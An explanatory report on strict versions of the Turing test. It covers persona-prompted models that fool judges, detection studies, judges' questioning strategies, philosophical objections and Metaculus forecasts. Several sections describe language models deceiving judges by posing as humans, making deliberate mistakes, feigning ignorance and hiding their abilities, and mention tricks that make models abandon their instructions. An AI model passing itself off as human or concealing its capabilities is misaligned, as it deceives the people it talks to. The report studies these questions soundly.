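None of these tests fully met the requirements for length or expertise, so none met all three conditions. The longest Finnish games fell 20 minutes short of two hours. The Turing Hotel had the most technical participants, but working in computing does not make someone an expert on how language models fail. The tests came closer to being adversarial, since most judges were free to ask hard questions, but nobody told the confederates that their only job was to defeat the machine.

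When Jones and Bergen published their results in May 2026, they still listed tests lasting an hour or more and tests with experts in AI or psychology as future work. A single search of preprints from September 2025 onwards found no test that met all of Barnett's conditions, but it did not cover news reports and could have missed a test announced elsewhere.

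## What expert judges, adversarial questioning and longer conversations change

Each of Barnett's three conditions should make a machine easier to catch by giving judges more questions, better questions or more help from the confederates. No published test has combined all three, but researchers have lengthened the conversation, surveyed judges about their knowledge of AI, and analysed which questions worked.

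### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 15-minute games that judges could not end early, to find out whether five minutes was too short. The 205 participants, all from Prolific, completed 396 games, and the median conversation had 22 messages instead of eight. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

| Machine | Win rate in 5-minute games (Prolific) | Win rate in 15-minute games (Prolific) |
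|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, then GPT-5, with persona | 76% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 65% | 56% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 17% |

Both language models passed again, since judges were not significantly better than chance at picking out the human. Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure did not cause their earlier results.

However, every score in the table fell. The largest drop is hard to interpret because the model changed. Llama and ELIZA were unchanged, and each lost about ten points. Neither drop is statistically significant alone, but if the two groups of judges were equally good, chance would produce a combined change this large only about 2% of the time. The judges in the longer games were a different group, recruited later, so they may have been more used to AI. Extra time probably helped them a little, but not enough to reliably identify either language model.

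Llama's win rate fell by about nine points when the time tripled. If it fell by nine more with every further tripling, which is pure extrapolation, Llama would win about 38% of two-hour games. That would be a poor score against one confederate, but Barnett's rule is more lenient when there are five, because a machine fails only if more than half of the judges rank it last of the six. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for GPT-4, about 27% would. Longer conversations alone may therefore not make Barnett's test very hard to pass.

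Even with 15 minutes, Jones and Bergen's judges had to divide their time between two candidates. In the Kurzweil-Kapor wager, each interview lasts two hours, so a judge would spend about 16 times as long on each candidate. Jones and Bergen's judges saw about 11 replies from each candidate, and at the same pace they would have seen almost 90 in two hours.

Comparing longer and shorter games within an experiment is less informative. In the five-minute games, judges did better against Llama in longer games but worse against ELIZA, probably because judges who recognised ELIZA at once could end the game, while those who were unsure continued. In the 15-minute games, where nobody could stop early, the number of messages had no effect on accuracy.

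### What only a long conversation tests

A machine pretending to be a person has to invent a life and keep its details consistent, which gets harder as the conversation goes on. Ten statements about that life make 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and 80 make 3,160. A judge can ask about a sister in the first ten minutes and come back to her age an hour later.

Older chatbots failed this kind of check quickly. Kurzweil caught Eugene Goostman losing track of what he had just told it. Language models are much less likely to forget this way because they receive the earlier conversation again each time they reply. Someone typing 40 words a minute for two hours would produce 4,800 words, far less than current models can take in. A judge might even learn more from a memory that is too good. Unless instructed otherwise, a model can repeat the exact wording it used an hour ago, which a person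 would have forgotten.

A long test also lets a judge see whether the candidate learns, provided the judge does more than make small talk. The judge could invent a card game in the first half-hour, play a few rounds, and change a rule later. A person would probably misunderstand something at first, improve with practice, and perhaps get bored or start to cheat. A machine would have to imitate this progression, including its speed.

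No published Turing test has measured consistency or learning over two hours, so the case for long conversations still rests mostly on argument.

### Judges without a time limit

The strongest result against a language model comes from a test with no time limit. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as possible. They included the criterion's benchmark, the game between a man and a woman, which other experimenters had left out.

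The judge sat in one room with two laptops, one for each candidate, and the human candidates sat in another room. Everyone practised with the software first. After deciding, the judge stuck a "HUMAN" note on one laptop and a "COMPUTER" note on the other, then moved a chess piece in front of a camera to call the experimenter. Each person took part in only one game.

Temtsin and colleagues analysed 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo and 37 man-woman games. Judges identified the machine in 36 of its games but gave the right answer in only 16 of the man-woman games, so the machine fooled them 3% of the time and the men 57%. On Copeland's reading of the criterion, GPT-4-Turbo fell far short, because it had to fool judges about as often as the men did.

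Something other than the unlimited time must explain most of the difference between this result and Jones and Bergen's. The judges here took an average of only 14 minutes over the machine games, almost exactly the time that Jones and Bergen's judges had when they failed to identify GPT-5 as the machine.

The machine is the most likely explanation for how well the judges did. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and although it was supposed to be a student, its instructions asked for an odd combination of formal language and frequent grammatical mistakes, in answers of up to two sentences. Jones and Bergen found that without a good persona, even GPT-4o, a slightly newer model, did no better than ELIZA. The setting may also have helped the judges, because people in a quiet room with an experimenter outside have fewer distractions than people at home.

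Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer scientists and philosophers as judges because Turing had said that judges should not be experts about machines, so expertise can't explain why they caught the model almost every time. The test shows that ordinary people can do this if the imitation is poor. The researchers suggest that the result may extend to other models. That seems doubtful after GPT-4.5's results, but they could check by repeating the experiment with a current model and a better prompt.

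They also found no relationship between a game's length and whether the judge was right. But judges made only one mistake in 37 machine games, so there was almost no variation in accuracy for length to explain.

In a smaller test with a similar result, Restrepo Echavarría ran ten seven-minute games with ChatGPT-4, and judges correctly identified it in nine. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the write-up does not make clear whether judges talked to both candidates at once or whether the participants were in a controlled setting. Restrepo Echavarría concluded that ChatGPT-4 had a 0.98% probability of passing, but that figure seems to be the probability that judges who were only guessing would be right in exactly nine games out of ten (10/1,024). Ten games are also too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, since the result is consistent with rates from about 56% to almost 100%.

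### Does knowing about AI help?

An expert judge should know which tasks current models find difficult and which signs of humanity they can easily fake. To see whether such knowledge helps, Jones and Bergen asked participants how familiar they were with how language models work and how often they used chatbots. Neither measure consistently predicted how well people judged in either the five-minute or the 15-minute games.

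This is weak evidence about experts. A psychology student who has read a few articles may rate her knowledge as highly as an engineer who tests models for a living. Someone can also understand how models are trained without knowing how they behave in conversation. And people do not always rate themselves well. The undergraduates' estimates of their own accuracy were somewhat related to their real accuracy, but the Prolific workers' estimates were not.

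The experiments also measured each judge's skill only roughly. Participants in the five-minute study judged four games each, and luck alone gives a score based on four games a typical error of 25 percentage points. If judges' true accuracy varies by about ten points from person to person, even a perfect measure of skill would correlate with the scores at only about 0.38. If self-rated knowledge had a correlation of 0.3 with skill, its correlation with the scores would then be about 0.11, which would usually go undetected in a study with 158 judges.

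*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, an earlier experiment, did find that people who knew more about language models were better at detecting them, as were people who had played more games. The test was public and online, so its judges probably included more enthusiasts than a pool of psychology students would. The machines were also weaker, so they may have made more mistakes that a knowledgeable judge could notice.

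The benefit of practice matters for a strict test because organisers could train their judges. Jones and Bergen did not tell participants after each game whether they had judged correctly, which made it hard to learn. They suggest that later experiments should let judges practise with feedback.

### Clues that judges miss

Training judges can only help if a machine's writing contains clues to find. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a judge might fail to tell a machine from a person. The machine's answers may be the same as people's, in which case no judge could do better, or they may differ in ways that the judge misses or misinterprets.

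Zhao and colleagues collected answers from people and GPT models to questions about short stories involving deception, irony and misunderstandings. They then showed each of more than 3,800 judges two answers to the same question, one from a person and one from a machine. The researchers also trained a simple statistical model to identify an answer's source using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors.

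The statistical model was right 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, so even the newer model's answers contained many clues. But people's ability to pick out the human answer fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5, on a scale where zero means guessing. When GPT-5 judged its own generation's answers, it scored about 2.

People did better when the researchers asked which answer came from the AI than when they asked which came from a human, although the two questions are logically equivalent. With GPT-5's answers, participants scored 0.77 on the first question and 0.27 on the second. Frequent chatbot users had an advantage only on the first. An organiser who wants a demanding test might therefore ask judges to identify the AI, as Barnett does in his example.

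The judges in this experiment read single written answers and could not ask questions. A persona prompt might remove some of the clues, since a model can easily add typing errors. But the experiment gives some reason to think that experts could do much better than the judges in existing tests.

*Inverse Turing Bench* provides similar evidence from conversations. Its automated judges read pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and had to identify the one with a human candidate.

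| Judge | Accuracy overall | Without persona prompt | With persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89% | About the same | About the same |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| People | 55% | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero is a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models. The persona prompt greatly reduced the accuracy of people and language models but made no real difference to GPTZero's. Apparently, a young person's slang can hide a machine from anyone who reads for meaning without removing the statistical patterns. GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, which isn't a language model and produces different patterns, while the two language models identified ELIZA as a machine every time.

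The advantage may not last against newer machines. The best automated judges were released after the models they judged, and may have been trained on those models' writing. The study also found no simple relationship between conversation length and any judge's accuracy, although it included few long conversations.

The result makes the rules on outside tools very important for a strict test. The wager seems to rule out detection software, but Barnett's rules leave the matter open. If every judge used such software, the machine would have to evade the software as well as fool the experts, and two hours of conversation would provide much more text for the software to analyze.

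### Judges who know the person

Knowing the human candidate can also help a judge. But in the experiment by Wellyanto and colleagues, a researcher's friends did not do significantly better than guessing when they tried to tell the researcher from a machine.

The set topic took away most of friends' advantage as judges. In the preliminary games between people, participants could lose their prize money for asking unrelated personal questions, so friends had to rely on vocabulary, personality, and the few facts that came up naturally.

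Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a separate study, the Individual Turing Test, in which a person's acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely that person was to have written them. Machines failed to convince the acquaintances but did far better with strangers. This fits the idea that familiarity helps judges when they can use it, though ranking replies is easier than running a conversation.

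Barnett requires judges to know about AI, which is different from knowing a particular person. A machine that could not imitate somebody's brother might still convince an expert that it was human. For a test of general intelligence, it makes sense to exclude friends as judges, as Kurzweil and Kapor did.

### Which questions worked

Being adversarial means asking questions that a machine will find hard, and most of Jones and Bergen's judges did not do this. They made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the candidate's day or job. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind that Turing used in most of his examples. (Judges often used several approaches in one game.)

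The judges who did best typed something strange, such as nonsense, or used a known trick for making a language model abandon its instructions. Few judges tried either approach. Jones and Bergen do not know whether these approaches worked, perhaps because they were unlike the conversations the model was trained on, or whether skilful judges happened to prefer them. Assigning approaches to judges at random could settle this.

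Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least effective for telling machines from people. This counts against Kapor's expectation that a machine would fail when a judge asked about bodies and feelings. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a great deal of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Kapor was thinking of experiences that nobody has written down, which are harder to ask about than he may have assumed.

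The undergraduates asked more questions about logic and mathematics than the Prolific workers, who preferred to ask about emotions or try to get candidates to say something taboo. But the students were more accurate than the workers with all but one of the approaches, so their choice of questions explains only part of their advantage.

To justify their verdicts, judges most often cited the candidate's writing style or the flow of the conversation. They were more accurate when they considered how directly a candidate answered, or noticed that a candidate did not know something. But machines can fake ignorance, and Temtsin and colleagues note that an earlier two-party test prompted GPT-4 to be bad at maths and willing to admit that it knew little. Eugene Goostman relied on the same excuse, which an adversarial judge would not accept.

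These habits also limit what extra time can achieve, because a judge who spends five minutes on small talk may well spend two hours on it. Judges would need expertise and effort to use the extra time for harder questions.

### Why good questions stop working

One commentator beat the public version of Jones and Bergen's game by asking how many words his own sentence contained, a question that happened to work against the models of 2025.

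A model that replies immediately has to produce the number without counting. The commentator suspected that the trick would fail against a model that reasons privately before answering. Such a model can list and number the words, then type the right answer in a suitably irritated tone. Developers could also train a model on such questions once people start sharing them.

With a small change, the same question can expose a machine that answers correctly. If a judge pastes in a 140-word paragraph and asks for a word count, a person will probably refuse, guess, or take a minute and get it slightly wrong, so a quick, exact answer would point to the machine. Turing's respondent avoided this trap by taking half a minute over a sum and getting it wrong.

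Tricks that make a model ignore its instructions are likely to stop working for the same reason, since developers try to block them. *Inverse Turing Bench* analysed its judges' mistakes in more detail but deliberately omitted a list of clues that others could exploit.

Barnett's judges need to know how the newest models fail, but he did not say whether they can practise with the AI before the test. If a company entered an unreleased model, the judges would know only its predecessors, and many of their best questions could be out of date. A two-hour conversation would give them time to discover new weaknesses, which is a good reason to combine expert judges with a long test.

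### What the confederates can do

A judge chooses between the machine and real people, so the machine can pass more easily when the people are unconvincing. Some participants have been unconvincing on purpose. Temtsin and colleagues describe how players in Human or Not? could imitate a chatbot to mislead their partner, which Barnett's rules forbid.

Jones and Bergen's analysis suggests that a confederate could seem more human to a judge by answering directly and admitting ignorance of something any AI would know. An expert confederate can also avoid the tidy, agreeable style that people associate with chatbots. None of this is certain to work, since a machine can be instructed to do the same.

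Payment gives confederates a reason to try. In preliminary games between people, Wellyanto and colleagues paid the judge and the real person $5 each when the judge was right, and the impostor $10 when the judge was wrong.

Another design lets the humans work together more closely. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes the Turing Game, in which two people and a machine talk together and nobody has the fixed role of judge. The people win only if both identify the machine. They can question each other, compare suspicions and form an alliance, but the machine can read everything they write and copy whatever seems to work. Jones and Bergen avoided this problem by keeping the two conversations separate, so the machine never saw the human candidate's answers.

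Shared local knowledge is a more obvious way to prove one is human. Most of the undergraduates who competed with GPT-4.5 lost despite having it, perhaps because the prompt gave the model some of the same knowledge. Questions about local details nobody has written down, such as which lift in the psychology building always gets stuck, might work better.

The rules on outside tools also matter. The wager seems to let the machine, but not the confederates, search the web during the interview. The machine could then find any online fact more easily than a person could remember it. If judges could go online too, they could check a candidate's claims about a school or an employer. A confederate could then prove who he was by posting an agreed word on his public profile. That would end the test quickly without revealing anything about the machine's intelligence.

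A machine that has to invent a life history can choose a dull one that is easy to keep consistent. A confederate who tells the truth can draw on a lifetime of details, including awkward ones that nobody would bother to make up. The wager allows confederates to lie, but lying would give up this advantage.

At the extreme, judges and confederates could agree on a password before the test, and any machine would fail. The wager's committee and Metaculus's administrators would presumably call this cheating, but the limits of legitimate shared knowledge are less clear. For example, two AI experts who went to the same conference could ask each other what went wrong at the dinner. Organisers could prevent this by recruiting judges and confederates who have never worked in the same place or attended the same events, but the confederates would then lose one of their best ways to prove they are human.

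## Objections to the test as a criterion of intelligence

Even a perfectly run strict test may be a poor criterion of intelligence. Some critics think an intelligent machine could fail it, others that an unintelligent one could pass it, and others that it measures something other than intelligence. Strict conditions answer some of these objections but strengthen others.

### Questions that only a person could answer

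In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French makes the best-known argument that the test demands too much. He accepts Turing's claim that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but rejects the claim that people would soon be able to build one, because he thinks only something that had lived as humans do could pass.

French thinks Turing's game is a test for thinking like a human being, and he illustrates this with a parable about a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify a machine as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, whatever experiments they run. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses, because the philosophers have invented a test for flying like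 a Nordic seagull.

French's judge tries to identify the machine by asking what French calls subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on unconscious associations between ideas. For example, she might ask how plausible "Flugly" is, from 0 to 10, as a child's name for a teddy bear, or as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most people would find it sweet for the bear, because it reminds them of "snugly" and "cuddly", but implausible for the star. A machine cannot look up "Flugly", because the word is made up. Before the test, the judge puts 50 to 100 such questions to a group of people. She then asks both candidates the same questions, and the one whose ratings are closer to the group's average is almost certainly the human.

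French argues that organisers could not ban these questions, because ordinary ones depend on the same associations. "Rate dry leaves as hiding places" uses only everyday words, but no definition of dry leaves includes the fact that children hide in piles of them. If judges could ask only for facts, such as the capital of France, they could not test whether a candidate can draw analogies, which French considers part of any intelligence. He adds that our bodies affect what we say. A person with eyes on their knees would have different associations with cycling, crawling and long trousers, and a patient judge could discover this through text alone.

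Kapor made a similar argument in the wager, that a machine cannot learn about bodies and feelings from books. He thought that book learning builds on experience, and that much of what experience teaches is tacit, meaning we know it but cannot put it into words. Both arguments assume that a machine cannot infer from people's writing what they never state outright.

The computer scientist Peter Turney tested that assumption on French's own examples in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001). He used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to count how often words appeared near each other. For "Flugly", he searched for words beginning with "Flu", which appeared near "bear" on 421 of 508,833 pages about teddy bears, but near "actress" on only one of 12,216 pages about glamorous actresses. On a scale from 1 to 10, the bear scored 10, the actress 1 and an accountant in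 a comic film 2. The program also rated radios as musical instruments at 4, where French had suggested 3 or 4 in 1990.

Turney's demonstration was crude. His scale for the names always gave the lowest item 1 and the highest 10, so only the middle rating added information beyond the order. The single match for the actress came from a page about the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board. When he asked about the smell of a wet bath towel, the program found nothing and answered 5 by default. Still, the program answered most of French's questions sensibly using only word counts, and language models learn much finer patterns from much more text. French has revised his assessment since such large collections of data became available.

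The Finnish experiment of 2026 gives some evidence from live conversation. Segersven and Henttonen sorted the judges' 178 question-by-question verdicts by the kind of clue the judge relied on. They scored each kind by subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the total, including undecided verdicts. Guessing scores about 0, and always being right scores 1.

| Clue | Verdicts | Score |
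|---|---|---|
| Slang, grammar and other features of language | 58 | −0.35 |
| Memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known strengths and weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and the senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who looked for signs of a body did no better than guessing, which weakens both French's and Kapor's arguments. But there were only 14 verdicts, and these judges had no survey results to compare the answers with. In the rock-climbing test, the model was unconvincing about fear, which supports French and Kapor. Questions about bodily experience may still expose a machine when judges know that experience well. An expert judge could also try French's survey method in a strict test, because neither the wager nor the Metaculus question clearly forbids preparing questions this way.

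### Lying and feigning ignorance

A human confederate can be honest, but the machine has to invent a life and hide anything it does too well to pass as human. According to UC San Diego, Jones calls the test "a game about lying" for the models. Hayes and Ford complained that passing takes "an artificial con artist" and described a Loebner Prize winner that mistyped words on purpose, then corrected them at human typing speed. The Finnish model used a prompt it had written itself, which stated that the aim was not to appear intelligent and warned against understanding everything too quickly.

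*Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that Turing's target was average human intelligence, and that models such as ChatGPT are unlikely to pass because nobody needs a machine that makes mistakes. But even if a company sells a model that answers accurately, anyone who wants a convincing impostor can add a page of instructions telling it to make mistakes.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, by the historian of computing Bernardo Gonçalves (2025), argues that Turing never wanted this kind of trickery. According to the paper, Turing expected machines to acquire human fallibility by learning, and a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. Gonçalves cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it automatically develops a structure chosen in advance.

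That reading seems too strict. The 1951 remark is about passing off a ready-made program as something the machine learnt, and a year later Turing said the machine could use all sorts of tricks to seem more man-like. In any case, neither the wager nor Barnett's question has a rule against building a machine to pass.

### What a failure shows

Defenders of the test can accept that it is unfair to machines. Turing proposed passing as a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one, so the failure of some intelligent machines does not weaken his argument. French agrees, and the islanders in his parable assure inventors that failing the Seagull Test "proves nothing". Turney rejects French's argument about subcognitive questions, but he also thinks a truly alien intellect would be bound to fail.

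If this reply is right, passing the test is still strong evidence of intelligence, but failing it is only weak evidence against it. Suppose an intelligent but unhuman machine has a 5% chance of passing a strict test, and an unintelligent one has a 0.1% chance. An observer who initially thinks the machine is 50% likely to be intelligent should raise that estimate to 98% if it passes, but lower it only to 49% if it fails.

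Stricter conditions make this imbalance worse. Longer conversations and expert judges make it harder for an unintelligent machine to pass, but they also give judges more chances to notice that an intelligent machine is not human. Years of failed strict tests would therefore be weak evidence that machines lacked intelligence, although each failure would count as a definite no under Barnett's definition.

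French also objects that the test is pass-or-fail, although intelligence comes in degrees. A dog is more intelligent than a sparrow, but both would fail. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* similarly argues that an all-or-nothing test does not show what partial success would look like. Win rates do measure partial success at imitation, but a machine might raise its win rate by using better slang, without becoming more intelligent.

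### Credulous judges

Other critics think the test is too easy because people readily see a mind in a machine, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect after the program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. Weizenbaum had published "How to Make a Computer *Appear* Intelligent" in 1962, before he wrote ELIZA. *Learning to Play* (2026) argues that ELIZA's success with superficial tricks showed the test's limits as a way to identify true artificial intelligence.

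However, ELIZA's admirers in the 1960s were not trying to tell it from a person. When judges had to choose between the two, they picked ELIZA as the human in only 23% of games. A credulous judge may think that both candidates have minds, but in a three-party test she still has to decide which one is human. Credulity affects the result more when there is only one candidate. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) says that this change to a single candidate weakens the test.

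Turing wrote in a 1948 report, quoted by Gonçalves, that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. In Turing's view, someone who has worked out the rules behind its behaviour will no longer be tempted to call it intelligent. Gonçalves suggests that this is one reason Turing did not want experts on machines as judges, since they might explain away whatever a machine did. This tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it is now known as the AI effect.

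If Gonçalves is right, a panel of AI experts might replace a bias towards machines with a bias against them. But judges in a Turing test do not know which candidate is the machine, so they cannot dismiss an answer because a machine gave it. A general prejudice against machines does not help them identify the machine, though their expertise can. The AI effect is more likely to matter after a machine passes, when people argue about what the result means.

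### Hayes and Ford's critique

When Hayes and Ford published their critique in 1995, the Loebner Prize was the most visible version of the Turing test. PC Therapist, a chatbot in the style of ELIZA, had won the first three contests. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, written after the first contest, Shieber (1993) concluded that the competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

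Hayes and Ford objected that the test is an experiment designed to detect nothing, and they also argued that its result depends on what the judge happens to know. Their example is the game between a man and a woman. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women tended to use a wider range of colour words than men. A judge who knew this could watch for a candidate who wrote "red" where a woman would have distinguished crimson from scarlet, so a man who wanted to win would have to learn the difference too. Researchers may always find more such differences, so the standard for passing is never fixed.

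ELIZA once seemed quite human, but by the time of the Loebner contests, judges immediately recognised any program resembling it as a machine. Some judges also mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-organised, informative paragraphs.

Hayes and Ford also object that the test is circular. If it measures "human conversational competence", the only way to define that competence is as the ability to pass the test.

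Gonçalves replies that they treated a thought experiment as a plan for a laboratory experiment. He says Turing was content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence until critics dismissed it in 1949 as a game of fixed rules. Two of them, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, insisted on a test of human language, and Turing agreed to one so that he could answer them. Gonçalves may well be right about Turing, but Kurzweil, Kapor and Barnett still need an experiment that somebody can run.

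Strict conditions fix much of what made the Loebner contests weak. An expert with two hours and a reason to be suspicious is unlikely to fall for an ELIZA-style program, and she has to compare it with people who are trying hard to seem human. The moving standard is harder to fix, since expert judges have to keep up with each new generation of models. The same machine, unchanged, might pass and then fail five years later, once judges had studied its transcripts. Researchers should therefore keep the model and test it again with better-prepared judges.

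The charge of circularity is less serious if passing the test is only evidence of intelligence. Researchers can then check whether machines that pass also do well at tasks unrelated to conversation. This check doesn't help someone who defines intelligence as the ability to pass, because no result could count against the definition.

### Humanlikeness and ability

The 2025 results suggest that the test may measure the wrong thing. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without improving its mathematics or reasoning, so the higher win rate did not reflect greater intelligence. UC San Diego quotes Bergen as saying that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". He says the models won by making human mistakes, and he doubts that Turing had such traits in mind.

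People can fail at imitation for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. Segersven and Henttonen cite imitation games in which second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns, although they had grown up in Finland. This difficulty does not show that they were less intelligent. Segersven and Henttonen therefore treat the Turing test as a measure of cultural competence, the ability to pass as a member of a particular social world. A machine's result also depends on its prompt, how many signs of membership the humans share, and what the judges believe about AI. For example, Finnish judges who trusted colloquial language were right in only two of 23 verdicts.

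By 2026, the best AI systems could solve research problems in mathematics and complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours. Most people can do neither, but they pass as human without effort. A system with these abilities has to hide them to pass the test.

Being good at useful work does not guarantee being good at imitating people. GPT-4o without a persona had a lower win rate than ELIZA, which cannot program, so win rate is a poor basis for choosing a programmer.

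It is less clear whether a machine could be an excellent imitator and still be bad at most intellectual work. This is quite plausible if the test is five minutes of small talk, but less so in a strict test, where judges can set puzzles, ask for explanations or teach the candidate a new game. *The flawed Turing test* predicted that the first machines to pass would be systems built for that purpose. The prediction was wrong about short tests, because GPT-4.5, a general-purpose model, needed only a prompt to pass one. It could still be right about the strict test if passing it takes special training.

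In the 2026 games between language models, imitation scores roughly followed standard benchmarks, and the model judges asked about science and logic more often than people do in Turing tests. Mitropolsky and colleagues also ran games in which the judges could not rely on a model's stated identity or surface style and had to ask substantive questions, and the relationships between the models stayed mostly stable. Imitation may therefore be a better guide to ability when judges test ability, which Jones and Bergen's judges did in only 12% of games.

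Even with good questions, a machine only has to match the human confederates to pass, so a pass does not show whether it has the abilities of an educated person or can do far more and hides it. A machine's results on the work itself are much more useful than a pass for deciding what work to give it.

Hayes and Ford went further and argued that researchers should give up imitation as a goal. Early inventors of flying machines copied birds' beaks, feathers and flapping wings, but progress came when people such as the Wright brothers stopped copying birds and worked on lift, power and stability as separate problems. Hayes and Ford also thought a truly human-like program would be nearly useless, because the most valuable programs do what people cannot.

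This is good advice about what to build, but it does not show that a machine that passed the test would lack intelligence, just as the existence of jets does not show that a perfect mechanical seagull could not fly.

### The Chinese room

Block's lookup table was an objection to one kind of machine, but the philosopher John Searle's 1980 argument against "strong AI" applies to any computer program. Harnad's *Minds, Machines and Searle* summarises strong AI as the belief that the mind is a computer program, that the brain is irrelevant, and that the Turing test is decisive.

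Searle imagines a man who speaks English but no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man recognises the characters only by their shapes and follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are writing to a native speaker. The room has passed a Turing test in Chinese, but the man has not understood a word. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

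According to the systems reply to Searle, if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and notes. The man is only one part of that system and does the job of a computer's processor. His not understanding Chinese doesn't show that the system doesn't, just as a person can understand Chinese even though no single nerve cell in their brain does.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. If asked in English whether he understood Chinese, the man would say no, but if asked in Chinese, he would write that he did, and could then discuss a poem in detail. Supporters of the systems reply can therefore question Searle's assumption that the English answer is true of everything going on in the man's head.

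Much of the example's persuasiveness also comes from picturing a man quietly consulting a book. If the book contained Llama-3.1-405B, the man would need about 26,000 years to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, at one arithmetic operation per second. The model performs roughly two operations per token for each of its 405 billion parameters. This does not refute Searle, whose point does not depend on speed, but it makes the man's own impressions a poor guide to what the whole process can do.

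Stricter test conditions don't affect Searle's argument, because he grants from the start that the program passes. If he is right, a machine could converse with experts for two hours or longer without understanding anything.

How much this matters depends on what "understanding" means. It can mean being able to explain a text, draw conclusions from it, and notice when a question about it makes no sense. Passing a strict test is good evidence of understanding in this sense, and the systems reply explains how a room could understand when the man in it does not. Understanding can also mean a conscious experience of grasping what the words mean. A transcript cannot show that this experience is present, and neither does the systems reply.

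Turing treated intelligence and consciousness as separate questions. Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written the sonnet. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. We couldn't be sure that other people think either, yet we normally assume they do. He agreed that consciousness held some mystery, but did not believe we had to solve it before answering his question about machines.

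*Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) makes a similar distinction and notes that a system can perform well, and even behave in some human ways, without necessarily being conscious. Harnad is less willing to separate the questions. He thinks manipulating symbols, however well, is not enough to have a mind. The strict test is easier to defend as a criterion of intelligence if its supporters make no claim about consciousness.

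### Proposed successors

Many critics have suggested replacements for the test. Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, favours a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must also match what people can do in the physical world. French, in *Peeking Behind the Screen*, considers this unnecessary because he thinks text is enough to reveal physical differences. Other tests are narrower. The *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* lists the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to, and a Visual Turing Test with yes-or-no questions about a picture. French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, would rather have computers interact with people than imitate them, while Hernández-Orallo (2020) wants machines to replace people both as the models to imitate and as the judges. The Generalized Turing Test (Mitropolsky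 and colleagues, 2026) allows machines in both roles. An agent A passes against an agent B if a copy of B can do no better than slightly above chance at telling A's imitation from another copy of B. In the basic version, A can fail because it has never interacted with B. For example, if all copies of B share a secret password, the judge can ask for it. In another version, A can question a copy of B first and learn the password. French's objection to imitation still applies, however, because A could be far more capable than B and fail only because it cannot reproduce B's habits.

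## When forecasters expect a strict test to be passed

Forecasters still use the strict Turing test despite these objections. Its rules are public, and people may one day be able to tell whether a machine has met them, which is not true of most definitions of general intelligence. The Metaculus forecast for Barnett's test can be compared with several similar forecasts.

### The record of question 11861

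A Metaculus forecast of a date has a median and two quartiles. According to the combined forecast, the event has an even chance of happening before the median, a one in four chance of happening before the lower quartile, and a one in four chance of happening after the upper quartile. Copies of Metaculus' pages from February, September and October 2025 show how the forecast changed.

| Date of copy | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Forecasters |
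|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 23 May 2026 | 4 December 2028 | 19 August 2033 | 171 |
| 19 September 2025 | 29 September 2026 | 11 April 2029 | December 2033 | 174 |
| 30 October 2025 | 9 November 2026 | 10 May 2029 | October 2033 | 175 |

The newest of these figures are about a year old, so the forecast may have changed a lot. In February 2025, users also gave a 1.6% chance that no machine would pass the test before 2100.

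The median forecast date became five months later between February and October 2025, although Jones and Bergen released their GPT-4.5 results in March. Users may have reasoned, sensibly, that five-minute games with ordinary judges are weak evidence of how a model would do in two hours with experts. They may also have already expected such a result and so had no reason to change their forecasts.

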